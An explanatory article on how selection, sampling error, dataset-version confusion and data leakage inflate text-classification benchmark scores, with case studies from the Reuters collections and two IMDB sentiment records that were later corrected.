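# Reproducibility and inflated benchmark scores in text classification research

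## What a benchmark score measures and how selection inflates it

Text classification is the task of assigning one or more labels from a fixed list to a piece of text. Email providers use it to catch spam, and librarians use it to file papers by subject. In a standard research example, the classifier has to mark a sentence from a film review, such as "two good actors cannot rescue a tired plot", as positive or negative. Researchers usually build a classifier by supervised learning, which means fitting a statistical model to texts that people have already labelled. They then count how often the model gives the right label to other texts.

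A benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed measure of success. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to a few rules: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. A leaderboard is a published table of that ranking. Some organisers run the leaderboard on a server and keep the test labels private. For most of the older text datasets, the test labels are public, and the leaderboard is often just a results table that each new paper copies from earlier papers and extends by a row. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark is now the main way to justify a new algorithm.

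### Training, validation and test sets

Careful researchers split the labelled texts into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose among versions of the model, and use the test set only once, to compute the final score. The versions may differ in their hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data.

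Yao, Mao and Luo (2019) followed this pattern in *Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, with a method that turns a collection of texts into a network of words and documents. For the film-review sentences, they had 7,108 training texts and 3,554 test texts. They set aside a random tenth of the training texts, about 710, for validation. They trained for at most 200 passes and stopped early if the validation error did not fall for ten passes.

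A model's score on its training texts is almost no evidence of how well it will classify new ones, because a large model can memorise the texts it was trained on. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight pretrained language models on the test texts of three small language tasks, and the models then scored between 98.9% and 100% on those texts. A validation score is a better guide, but it still tends to be too high for the version selected because of it. As Raschka notes in the lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2*, the test score is an unbiased estimate only if the test texts and the model are chosen independently. Changing the model after looking at its test score breaks that condition.

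### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. It can hide failure on rare classes. If 50 of 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that lets every message through has an accuracy of 95% but catches no spam.

The F1 score shows the failure of such a filter. For a single class, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, recall (R) is the share of the class's true members that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The idle filter has an F1 of 0 on spam and about 97 on ordinary mail. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes, here about 49. Micro-F1 is computed by pooling the hits and errors of all classes, then applying the formula once.

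When every text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, as Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* Each mistake counts once as a false alarm, for the class the classifier chose, and once as a miss, for the class it should have chosen. Pooled precision and pooled recall are therefore both the number of correct labels divided by the number of texts, which is the accuracy. This no longer holds when texts can have several labels. Micro- and macro-F1 can also differ widely. In the survey, the pretrained language model BERT scores 86.4 in micro-F1 and 67.9 in macro-F1 on a large archive of Reuters stories with 103 topics, so it must do much worse on the rare topics.

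### The datasets that recur

Six English datasets turn up again and again in this literature.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to Usenet discussion groups | 20 | 11,314 | 7,532 |
| R8 | Reuters news stories from 1987 | 8 | 5,485 | 2,189 |
| R52 | Reuters news stories from 1987 | 52 | 6,532 | 2,568 |
| Ohsumed | Medical abstracts, by disease | 23 | 3,357 | 4,043 |
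| MR | Single sentences from film reviews | 2 | 7,108 | 3,554 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

Scores on different versions of a dataset are not comparable, and the name in the first column does not always identify which version a paper used. Yao and colleagues built their Ohsumed from 13,929 abstracts on cardiovascular disease and dropped every abstract with more than one category, which left 7,400. The University of Trento's *Text Categorization Corpora* page offers the set of 13,929 and a larger one of 34,389. The same page has a version of 20 Newsgroups with 19,997 posts and no fixed split, while the version in the table has 18,846 posts and a standard split.

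Most of these test sets are small, which limits how finely they can separate one method from another.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample. Suppose a classifier would label a share p of all such texts correctly if the supply were endless; call p its true accuracy. On n independent test texts the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Its variance is np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the accuracy, and the standard deviation of that accuracy, its standard error, is

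√(p(1 − p)/n).

For MR, with n = 3,554 and p = 0.77, the standard error is √(0.1771/3,554), or about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many texts. On IMDB, a classifier with 90% accuracy has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, according to a class handout from Oberlin College. For a score of 77% on MR, the interval is about 75.6% to 78.4%. Many published results fit inside a band that wide. Yao and colleagues report MR scores for seventeen methods, and ten of them are between 76.2% and 77.8%.

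In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the coin-toss model with the spread of scores they got by redrawing the data at random and retraining. The two matched well on one image task and two language tasks. Redrawing the data was also the largest source of variation they measured, and changing only the random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. They caution that if a classifier's errors are correlated because some test texts resemble each other, the test set has fewer independent texts than its size suggests, and the true error in the score is larger than the formula gives.

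### The best of many tries

The formula applies to one model that the researcher fixed in advance. Suppose instead that a researcher trains 30 versions of a classifier for MR, each with a true accuracy of exactly 77%. Their test scores still differ, because each version happens to do well on some of the 3,554 texts and badly on others. If the researcher reports the highest score, that score is 77% plus the most favorable of the 30 chance errors.

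The expected size of that error has an exact form. Measure the errors in standard errors and treat them as independent draws from a normal distribution with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The largest of k draws has the value x when one draw lands on x and the other k − 1 fall below it. The draw at x can be any of the k, so the expected maximum is

k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives twice this integral, which is the expected distance from the lowest draw to the highest, and includes a few lines of code to compute it. A University of Washington table lists the expected maximum for samples of up to 39. These values translate to MR as follows.

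| Versions tried | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Expected excess on MR, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8 |

The best of 30 equally good versions should score about 78.4% on the benchmark but about 77% on fresh texts. Picking the best of ten versions inflates the score by 1.1 points, and trying ninety more adds only another 0.7.

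Choosing the best version on a validation set puts the selection bias in the validation score instead of the reported test score. With 710 validation texts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the best of 30 versions has a validation score about 3.2 points too high. Its test score is still unbiased, as long as nobody used the test texts to choose it.

In practice, versions also differ in true accuracy, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true accuracies and sampling errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the winner's expected inflation on MR drops from 1.4 points to 1.0. When the true differences are much larger than the sampling error, the best version wins and its score is barely inflated.

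### Models that make the same mistakes

The 1.4-point figure also depends on the 30 versions erring independently. If all 30 gave identical answers, they would have the same score, and picking the highest would not inflate the result.

Real models lie in between. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. Similarity also stayed high among the models from large automated searches over hyperparameters and network designs.

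Among equally accurate models, agreement reduces the expected inflation of the best score, because only the texts on which the models differ can separate their scores. If the models have accuracy p and agreement s, the expected inflation is √((1 − s)/(2p(1 − p))) times what it would be for independent models. For 30 MR classifiers that agreed as often as the ImageNet models did (85%), the factor would be 0.65 and the expected inflation 0.9 points. This is only an illustration for text, because the 85% comes from images. Versions of one model that differ only in learning rate or seed may well agree more often, which would lower the inflation further.

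Mania and colleagues also describe how much larger the errors in scores could be in theory. If a researcher fixes k models before looking at a test set of n examples, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log k/n). But researchers usually design each model after seeing the last result, and in the worst case such adaptive choices can bias a score by as much as √(k/n). Going from 30 models to 3,000 multiplies the first bound by about 1.5 and the second by 10. Agreement between models is one reason benchmarks stay far from the worst case in practice.

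A large test set also limits how much selection can inflate scores, but the text datasets are small. Under the standard bound, which ignores similarity between models, ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images are enough to estimate the accuracy of 257,397 models, each 75.6% accurate, to within one percentage point, with a 95% probability that every estimate is that close. MR's 3,554 sentences are too few to do this for even one model.

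### Other ways to get a misleading number

Selection on test data is one of five recurring sources of inflation in text classification. The second is the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Rerunning the same code with another seed changes the score, so an author can report a lucky run without knowing it. The third is a weak baseline, an existing method that the authors ran with poor settings. This exaggerates the new method's lead but doesn't change its score. The fourth, mismatched data, has a similar effect when two papers use different texts or splits under the same dataset name. The fifth is leakage, in which information about the test labels reaches the model or the scoring procedure, for instance through copies of test texts in the training data.

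Rerunning the original code will not necessarily reveal any of these. Under the definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the professional computing society ACM, an independent team reproduces a result by obtaining it again with the authors' materials, and replicates it by obtaining it with materials the team developed independently. In machine learning, reproducing a result usually means using the same code and data, while replicating it usually means using a new implementation or new data. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so older computing papers may use them the other way round.

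A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* re-examined four political-science papers that predicted civil wars with complex models and reported an advantage over logistic regression, a much simpler method. It reproduced the published numbers, then corrected errors in the papers, including input variables that stood in for the outcome itself. After the corrections, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, the gap in scores fell from 0.14 to 0.015, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

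### A wrong score and a wrong ranking

Selection can inflate scores without making the ranking wrong. If every method on a leaderboard gains the same 1.4 points from selection, all the scores are too high but the order is still right. Fregonara and colleagues saw nearly this pattern when they tuned all their models on the test set. But if a new method gets 30 tries and an equally good rival gets one, the new method leads by 1.4 points on average, and the ranking is wrong.

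Rankings also have an advantage in sampling error, because two methods on one leaderboard are tested on the same texts. Texts that both classifiers get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. If two equally accurate classifiers agree on a share s of the n test texts, the standard error of the difference is √((1 − s)/n). On MR, for two classifiers with 77% accuracy, this standard error is 1.0 point if they err independently and 0.65 points if they agree on 85% of the texts.

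Evidence from outside text classification suggests that model rankings are more reproducible than accuracy scores. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by repeating the original collection procedure. As Fregonara and colleagues recount, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, mostly because the new images differed slightly in kind, but the order of the models was preserved. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes more generally that model rankings replicate to a surprising degree, while accuracies do not. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. It compared public rankings on a test set that entrants could query repeatedly with final rankings on a set that the organisers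 used once, and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

That record is less reassuring when methods have similar scores on small text datasets. The ten MR methods score within 1.6 points of one another, and a new draw of 3,554 test sentences could change their scores by about that much. Their order is therefore uncertain even if no researcher used the test set until the end.

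## Reuters news stories: one dataset name, several datasets

In the 1990s the field's main benchmark was a collection of news stories from the Reuters agency. Researchers reported results "on Reuters" but used different stories, topic lists, or divisions into training and test sets.

### How the collection split into versions

Reuters sent out the stories in 1987. The agency and the company Carnegie Group labelled them while developing CONSTRUE, a classifier built from hand-written rules. David Lewis later turned them into a research collection with several others' help. Debole and Sebastiani describe 135 topics, most of them from business and economics, in *An Analysis of the Relative Hardness of Reuters-21578 Subsets*. A story can belong to several topics or to none. Some topics have thousands of stories and others have very few.

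Until 1996 researchers worked with a version with 22,173 stories, known as Reuters-22173. According to the documentation in the UCI data archive, Lewis and Steve Finch corrected errors in its labels and formatting that autumn and removed 595 exact duplicates, which they recognised by timestamps that matched to the second. That left 21,578 stories, hence the name Reuters-21578.

Each collection also had more than one split. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* (2002) gathered the published results on five major versions. The last two columns of the table give scores for two classifiers that Yiming Yang ran on three of these versions in a 1999 study.

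| Version | Training texts | Test texts | Topics | WORD | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters-22173, Lewis split | 14,704 | 6,746 | 135 | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| Reuters-22173, Apté split | 10,667 | 3,680 | 93 | 31.0 | 85.2 |
| Reuters-22173, Wiener split | 9,610 | 3,662 | 92 | 29.0 | 82.0 |
| Reuters-21578, Apté split | 9,603 | 3,299 | 90 | – | – |
| Reuters-21578, Apté split, ten largest topics | 9,603 | 3,299 | 10 | – | – |

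Even "the Apté split of Reuters-21578" is ambiguous. The University of Trento page lists variants with 10, 90 and 115 topics. It also lists a separate version prepared by Yang, with a note that Yang and Sebastiani disagree about how many training and test texts it has. *Reuters-21578 text categorization collection*, a preprocessed copy on the site of the Czech research institute UTIA, omits every topic with only one story, which leaves 7,769 training texts and 3,018 test texts.

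### Unlabelled stories in the test set

Yang's study tested the effect of the dataset version by running the same classifiers on different versions. One classifier, WORD, learns nothing from the training set. It compares the words of a story with the names of the topics, and Yang built it only to measure how much learning adds. The k-nearest-neighbours method uses the topics of the most similar training stories to label a new one. A third classifier, LLSF, is a regression method.

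The scores are break-even points. Classifiers of this kind compute a confidence for each story and topic, and assign the topic if the confidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the break-even point is the value at which they are equal. Lewis, who had proposed the measure, later criticised it because sometimes no threshold makes them equal, and the reported value is then an artificial average of the two.

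K-nearest neighbours scored 69.0 on the Lewis split and 85.2 on the Apté split of the same collection. That 16-point difference is larger than the gap between the lowest and highest micro-averaged break-even scores that Sebastiani lists for learning methods on the Apté split (73.8 and 86.0).

The main cause was that 58% of the test stories in the Lewis split had no topic label. Any topic a classifier assigns to such a story counts as an error. Suppose a classifier assigns one topic to each of 1,000 single-topic stories and is right on 850. Precision and recall are both 85%. If the test set also contains 1,381 unlabelled stories (58% of the total) and the classifier assigns one topic to a fifth of them, the 276 extra labels are all errors. Recall is still 85%, but precision falls to 850/1,276, or 67%, and F1 falls to about 75%.

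Some of those "errors" may have been correct answers. Debole and Sebastiani report that the people who prepared Reuters-21578 found ample evidence that the original indexers had never considered 8,676 of its stories for labelling. If one of these stories was about wheat, a classifier that labelled it wheat was marked wrong. The Apté split leaves out these 8,676 stories and keeps the other 12,902. Some of the 12,902 also have no topic, but the indexers had decided that none applied to them.

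The results in Sebastiani's table suggest that unlabelled stories don't lower every method's score by the same amount, because the rankings change between versions of the dataset. Cohen and Singer tested two rule-learning methods, Ripper and Sleeping Experts, on three versions. Sleeping Experts led by 7.0 points (75.3 to 68.3) on the Lewis split of Reuters-22173, but Ripper led by 5.2 points (81.1 to 75.9) on the Apté split of the same collection. On the Apté split of Reuters-21578, the two were nearly level, at 82.7 for Sleeping Experts and 82.0 for Ripper. Sampling error on test sets of this size is too small to explain leads of 5 and 7 points in opposite directions. Different experimental settings may explain part of the change, but a reader who saw only one of the three results would have drawn a conclusion that another contradicts.

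### When two published scores may be compared

According to Sebastiani, results from different experiments can be compared only if the experiments use exactly the same stories and topics, the same split between training and test sets, and the same measure with the same parameter values.

Even when papers meet all three conditions, their scores may not be comparable. Rocchio is a simple method that builds one averaged word profile for each topic. On the Apté split of Reuters-21578 with 90 topics, three papers reported Rocchio scores of 62.5, 77.6 and 78.1. Sebastiani attributes such gaps to differences in how researchers preprocessed the text, which words they kept, and which parameter values they chose. Some may also have tuned parameters on the test set, which papers often didn't mention. A new method would appear to improve on Rocchio by over 15 points more if the baseline were the 62.5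 version rather than the 78.1 version.

For these reasons Sebastiani, following Yang, preferred direct comparison, in which the same researchers test both classifiers on the same collection under the same conditions. When no such experiment exists, readers can compare the classifiers indirectly if researchers have tested a shared baseline on both versions of the collection. The baseline's scores show roughly how much harder one version is than the other, and readers can judge each new method by its lead over the baseline.

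In the table, a neural network by Wiener and colleagues scored 82.0 on the Wiener split, and AdaBoost.MH, which combines many weak classifiers into a committee, scored 86.0 on the Apté split of Reuters-22173. Most of this 4-point gap came from the data. K-nearest neighbours scored 82.0 on the Wiener split and 85.2 on the Apté split, so the network tied with it and AdaBoost.MH beat it by only 0.8 points. With LLSF as the baseline, which scored 81.0 and 85.5, the network comes out ahead of AdaBoost.MH by half a point. An indirect comparison can therefore reveal that a lead of several points is false, but it cannot rank two methods this close together.

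Sebastiani drew only coarse conclusions from the table. Boosted committees, support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and regression methods formed a top group, with no good evidence for ranking them. (A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each.) Neural networks and some linear methods were slightly behind. Rocchio and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, were the weakest of the methods that learn. Even this order depended on the data, since an experiment by Joachims found methods from the top and bottom of the list similarly effective on topics with at least 300 training examples.

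CONSTRUE, the system for which the labels were made, achieved one of the highest scores ever reported for the collection, a break-even point of 90. Its developers measured it on a small test set from yet another version, and it is unclear whether they chose the test stories at random. Nobody has tested CONSTRUE on the standard versions, so this score, the best known on Reuters, cannot be compared with those of other methods.

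### Ten, 90 or 115 topics

After 1996 most researchers settled on Reuters-21578 and the Apté split, but they still chose different lists of topics. Of the 135 topics, 20 have no training story in this split, so no one can train a classifier for them. Of the remaining 115, 90 also have at least one test story. Some researchers used only the ten topics with the most training stories. They argued that methods cannot learn from a handful of examples, and that scores on rare topics are too noisy to interpret. Others replied that methods most needed to improve on the rare topics.

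Debole and Sebastiani measured how much the choice of topic list affects scores. They trained Rocchio, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines, and varied how they weighted and selected the words. Averaged over 48 experiments for each list, the micro-F1 scores were 85.2 on ten topics, 78.7 on 90 and 78.4 on 115. Using ten topics instead of 90 therefore raised the average score by 6.5 points with no improvement in any method.

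In Sebastiani's table, a decision tree scored 88.4 on ten topics, and the best score on 90 topics was 87.8, by a committee of classifiers. Subtracting 6.5 points to correct for the shorter list puts the tree at about 82, below the committee. This correction is rough because the gap between the lists varies by method. For four other classifiers that Dumais and colleagues tested on both lists, scores were 2.9 to 6.3 points higher on the ten-topic list.

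Micro-F1 drops only modestly because it mostly reflects performance on the common topics. The ten largest topics account for 2,787 of the topic labels in the test set and the other 80 for 957. Macro-F1, which weights every topic equally, fell from 72.4 on ten topics to 52.7 on 90 in the preprint of the study.

It then rose to 57.8 on 115 topics, although the 25 added topics average only 2.5 training stories each and have no test stories. A classifier that never assigns one of these topics makes no mistakes on it, and Debole and Sebastiani counted that as a perfect F1 of 100. With so few training examples, the tuned thresholds were often high enough for this to happen, which made the benchmark look easier.

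### RCV1-v2

Reuters later released a much larger archive for research, Reuters Corpus Volume 1. It was meant to contain every English-language story that Reuters journalists produced between August 20, 1996 and August 19, 1997. Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004) turned it into a benchmark in *RCV1*. Yang also wrote the 1999 study, and *RCV1* seems to be partly a response to the problems with the older collection.

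The team interviewed Reuters staff and studied internal documents to learn how Reuters labeled its stories. A rule-based program, descended from the system Carnegie Group built for Reuters, proposed labels, and human editors then reviewed each story. In 1997 the editors overruled at least one of the program's decisions on 79% of stories, so a classifier trained on the data learns more than the program's rules.

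The raw archive still had errors. Editors had used only 103 of the 126 topics on its list. Under Reuters policy, a story with a narrow topic should also have had the broader topics above it, but some of these were missing. The team added the missing topics and removed some stories, which reduced the total from 806,791 to 804,414. They called the result RCV1-v2 to distinguish it from the original, RCV1-v1. RCV1-v2 is the version on which BERT's micro-F1 and macro-F1 differed so widely in the survey by Scherp and colleagues.

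Lewis and colleagues also published the material needed for a fair comparison. Online appendices give the identifiers of the stories, the corrected labels, and the texts already converted to word vectors with a fixed training and test split. Researchers who use these files all share the same preprocessing, one of the background conditions that Sebastiani worried about. The team also ran several standard methods as baselines and released their counts of hits and errors for each topic, so later researchers can compute precision, recall or F1 with either kind of averaging.

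Between 2,500 and 30,000 stories still duplicate another story, depending on how duplicates are defined, and about 400 are not in English. Lewis and colleagues judged these numbers small enough to ignore for most purposes. They also warned that a research community can overfit even a correct dataset by refining the algorithms that already do well on it, so it needs new test collections from time to time.

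In *Test Collections*, Lewis expected RCV1 to replace Reuters-21578 within a few years. Adoption was slow at first, partly because Reuters required users to agree that any dispute would be settled in England. Debole and Sebastiani had heard that some American universities refused to sign.

### R8 and R52

Researchers still use the 1987 stories, mostly through two smaller datasets, R8 and R52, which contain only stories with a single topic. R8 covers eight of the ten largest topics. Wheat and corn drop out because a story about either normally has the label "grain" as well. R52 covers 52 of the 90 topics. Because each story has exactly one label, researchers can report plain accuracy and avoid thresholds and break-even points. Yao and colleagues used both datasets to test their graph network.

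The name R8 also refers to more than one dataset. Pinto (2007), in *Datasets*, describes an R8 with 5,839 training texts and 2,319 test texts. That version has the same number of classes as the one Yao and colleagues used, but 484 more stories.

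## IMDB film reviews: two record accuracies that did not hold

Andrew Maas and colleagues released the IMDB dataset in 2011 with a fixed split, so it does not have the version problem of the Reuters collections. Later papers generally report accuracy on the same test reviews, and the test set is large enough to keep sampling error small. Half of the labelled reviews are positive and half are negative, and the average review has about 230 words. The dataset also includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews, which some methods use to learn about language before they see any labels.

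Two record accuracies on IMDB turned out to be more than 3 percentage points too high. Both depended on the order of the reviews in the files.

### NB-SVM, the simple method to beat

In 2012 Wang and Manning published NB-SVM, a classifier that combines naive Bayes with a support vector machine. It weights n-grams, which are sequences of up to n consecutive words. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the n-gram's frequency in positive training reviews and its frequency in negative ones. If "waste of time" is 30 times as frequent in negative reviews, its weight is log(1/30), or about −3.4. The method represents each review by the weights of the n-grams it contains, and a linear classifier learns how much each one should count.

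Wang and Manning reported 91.22% with single words and word pairs. With the same method, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014), in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, reported 88.61% with single words, 91.56% with pairs added and 91.87% with triples added. The method does not use the meaning of words or any word order beyond three words in a row, so 91.87% is a natural minimum for more elaborate methods.

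### Paragraph Vector

Bag-of-words methods treat "powerful" as equally distant from "strong" and "Paris". Le and Mikolov (2014) tried to fix this in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* with Paragraph Vector, which learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each text. They trained two variants.

In the first variant, called distributed memory, a network predicts the next word in a review from the review's vector and the vectors of the preceding few words. Training adjusts these vectors in small steps to make the right word more probable. All reviews share the same word vectors, but each review has its own vector, which comes to hold information missing from the neighbouring words, such as the topic. In the second variant, distributed bag of words, the network uses only the review's vector to predict words drawn from the review.

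Le and Mikolov represented each IMDB review with 400 numbers from each variant. They learned the vectors from all 75,000 training reviews, labelled and unlabelled, and trained a small neural network to predict sentiment from the vectors of the 25,000 labelled ones. For the test reviews, they froze the word vectors and the network's weights and fitted only the new review vectors. They reported an accuracy of 92.58% (an error rate of 7.42%). The best earlier result was Wang and Manning's 91.22%.

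Later that year, Mesnil and three co-authors, including Mikolov, tried the method again, but their own implementation reached only 89.3%. To match the published figure, they followed a suggestion from Le and changed the shortcut that the program uses to compute word probabilities. They reported in a footnote that this gave 92.6% only when they did not shuffle the training and test data, and they called that result invalid.

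The choice of classifier may explain some of the gap, because Mesnil and colleagues used a linear classifier throughout, while Le and Mikolov had found that a neural network did better on these vectors. But a public attempt in 2017 with the open-source library gensim also fell well short. It shuffled the reviews before every pass, used shorter vectors of 100 numbers and a linear classifier, and reached an error rate of 9.84%. Even this figure is optimistic, because it is the lowest of many test results and comes from a random tenth of the test reviews. On the full test set, the lowest error rate was 10.23%.

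Paragraph Vector leads NB-SVM with triples by 0.7 points at 92.58% accuracy, but trails it by 2.6 points at the lower score of 89.3%. Le and Mikolov also seem to have ranked the method's two variants in the wrong order. They found distributed memory consistently better and reported an error of 7.63% for it alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification*, found the simpler distributed bag of words more effective. It also did better in the gensim attempt, with an error of about 10% against 15% or more for distributed memory.

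Paragraph Vector was still useful as part of a larger system. Mesnil and colleagues took a weighted average of its predictions and those of NB-SVM and a language model, choosing the weights on a validation set. This ensemble scored 92.57%, almost exactly the figure they had rejected for Paragraph Vector alone.

### How file order could reveal the label

Neither Mesnil and colleagues nor Li and colleagues explain why shuffling matters so much, so the following mechanism is an inference from how the method works.

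The IMDB download keeps positive and negative reviews in separate folders. A program that reads the folders in turn gets 12,500 positive reviews, then 12,500 negative ones. Training updates the shared weights after every few words, so the weights drift toward predicting words that are common in praise during the positive block, and drift back during the negative block. Each review's vector adjusts to the weights at the time the program reaches that review. The vectors of reviews in the same block therefore share something that does not come from the reviews' own text.

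If the test reviews are also in blocks, their vectors carry a similar trace. The classifier can learn from the training labels which trace goes with positive reviews and then recognise it in the test vectors. Shuffling removes the trace because a review's position is then unrelated to its label.

Freezing the shared weights before fitting the test reviews, as Le and Mikolov described, should reduce this drift. However, an example command that Mikolov shared for the experiment learns all the vectors in one run over a single file, so the drift would also affect the test reviews. In either case the advantage is useless in practice, because nobody can sort new reviews by sentiment before classifying them.

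### A record of 97.42%

Li and colleagues had improved on Paragraph Vector by training each review's vector to predict the review's word pairs and triples as well as its single words. Their method, DV-ngram, scored 92.14%. Thongtan and Phienthrakul (2019) changed one part of it in *Sentiment Classification Using Document Embeddings Trained with Cosine Similarity*.

DV-ngram measures how well an n-gram fits a review by the dot product of their vectors. The dot product grows when the vectors get longer, so training can raise it without making them point in more similar directions. Thongtan and Phienthrakul used the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors instead, which ignores length. The probability of n-gram w in review d becomes

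p(w | d) = exp(α cos θ_w) / Σ exp(α cos θ_v),

where the sum runs over all n-grams v in the vocabulary. Cosines only range from −1 to 1, so a constant α stretches them, and the best value was 6. The researchers tuned each method's hyperparameters on a fifth of the training reviews and averaged five runs. Cosine similarity scored 93.13%, one point above DV-ngram. This result still stands.

They then joined each review's vector to its NB-SVM-style n-gram weights and trained a linear classifier on the combination. The reported accuracy was 97.42%. Bingyu and Arefyev (2022), in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*, found the result suspiciously high for such a simple method and traced it to a mistake in how the code joined the two sets of features:

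1. The code kept the reviews in two text files. One had the single words of each review, and the other also had the pairs and triples.
2. Both files grouped the reviews into blocks by split and label, so that, for example, all positive test reviews were together. Within a block, the two files had the reviews in different orders.
3. The program took the review vectors from one file and the n-gram weights from the other, and joined them line by line.
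4. A line in the positive test block therefore combined the vector of one positive review with the n-grams of a different positive review.
5. The classifier learned from such mixed pairs, and the program also tested it on them.

Each mixed pair has a clear label only because both reviews come from the same class. Classifying new reviews this way would require knowing their labels first to pair them. This is leakage, although the classifier never sees a test label directly.

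Bingyu and Arefyev confirmed the explanation by randomly shuffling the reviews within each class, in both the training and the test set, before joining the features. The accuracy was 97.43%, practically the same as the record. When the joined features came from the same review, the accuracy was 93.68%.

### Why the mixed pairs were easier

Two reviews known to share a label are easier to classify than one, because if one is sarcastic or undecided, the other is probably clearer. When both sets of features come from the same review, they tend to be misleading for the same hard reviews.

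A rough calculation shows how much combining the two sets of features should help. Suppose each set gives a normally distributed score, with equal spread for positive and negative reviews, and the two scores are independent. If the sets have accuracies Φ(a) and Φ(b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, their best combination has accuracy Φ(√(a² + b²)). Bingyu and Arefyev report 91.29% for the n-gram weights alone, so b is 1.36. The cosine vectors score 93.13%, so a is 1.49. The combined value is 2.01, which corresponds to an accuracy of 97.8%.

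Thongtan and Phienthrakul built three ensembles with the same code, and the calculation comes within 0.6 points of the published score for each.

| Review vectors in the ensemble | Vectors alone | Ensemble as published | Estimate for independent evidence | Ensemble corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV-ngram | 92.14 | 96.95 | 97.5 | 93.16 |
| Dot product with a penalty on long vectors | 92.45 | 97.17 | 97.6 | 93.35 |
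| Cosine similarity | 93.13 | 97.42 | 97.8 | 93.68 |

The error raised all three scores by about 3.8 points, which left their order unchanged but changed how they ranked against other methods. In the paper's comparison table, 97.42% was ahead of a fine-tuned BERT model at 95.80%. The corrected 93.68% is behind BERT and three other neural methods, though it still beats NB-SVM with triples by 1.8 points.

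### How long the record stood

The paper appeared in July 2019 and the correction in May 2022. For almost three years, the best published accuracy on IMDB belonged to a linear classifier whose vectors came from IMDB text alone. A reader of the results table could reasonably have concluded that this kind of task did not need large pretrained models.

*Sentiment Analysis Using Averaged Weighted Word Vector Features*, a 2020 paper that also combined its model with NB-SVM, presented 95.6% as the state of the art, although both the 97.42% and BERT's 95.80% were already in print. Bingyu and Arefyev went on to combine the cosine vectors, which the error had not affected, with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT.

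Thongtan and Phienthrakul published a corrected second version with 93.68% in the abstract and a note in which they explain the mistake and express regret. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field, shows the new abstract and keeps the original version. HyperAI's *Sentiment Analysis On Imdb*, a public leaderboard, lists the ensemble at 93.68% and marks it "re-evaluated".

The correction to Paragraph Vector did not travel as well. The second version of Thongtan and Phienthrakul's paper still lists it at 92.58%, above DV-ngram at 92.14%. Li and colleagues had put DV-ngram 3.4 points ahead, using a score of 88.73% for Paragraph Vector that they attributed to Mesnil and colleagues. (The current text of that paper gives 89.3%, so the lower figure probably comes from an earlier version.)

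### Wrong labels in the test set

An accuracy of 97.42% means 645 mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews, which is below one estimate of how many of their labels are wrong.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten datasets. For IMDB, they trained a simple classifier and used it to flag 1,310 test reviews whose labels looked doubtful. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged review, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. This gave 725 errors, or 2.9% of the test set. The true number may be higher, because nobody checked the reviews that the classifier did not flag.

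If all 725 labels were wrong, a classifier that judged every review correctly would score 97.1%. To reach 97.42%, a model would have to repeat some of the errors, which can happen when wrong labels follow a pattern that also appears in the training set. But it would be strange for a linear classifier to outscore one that judged every review correctly.

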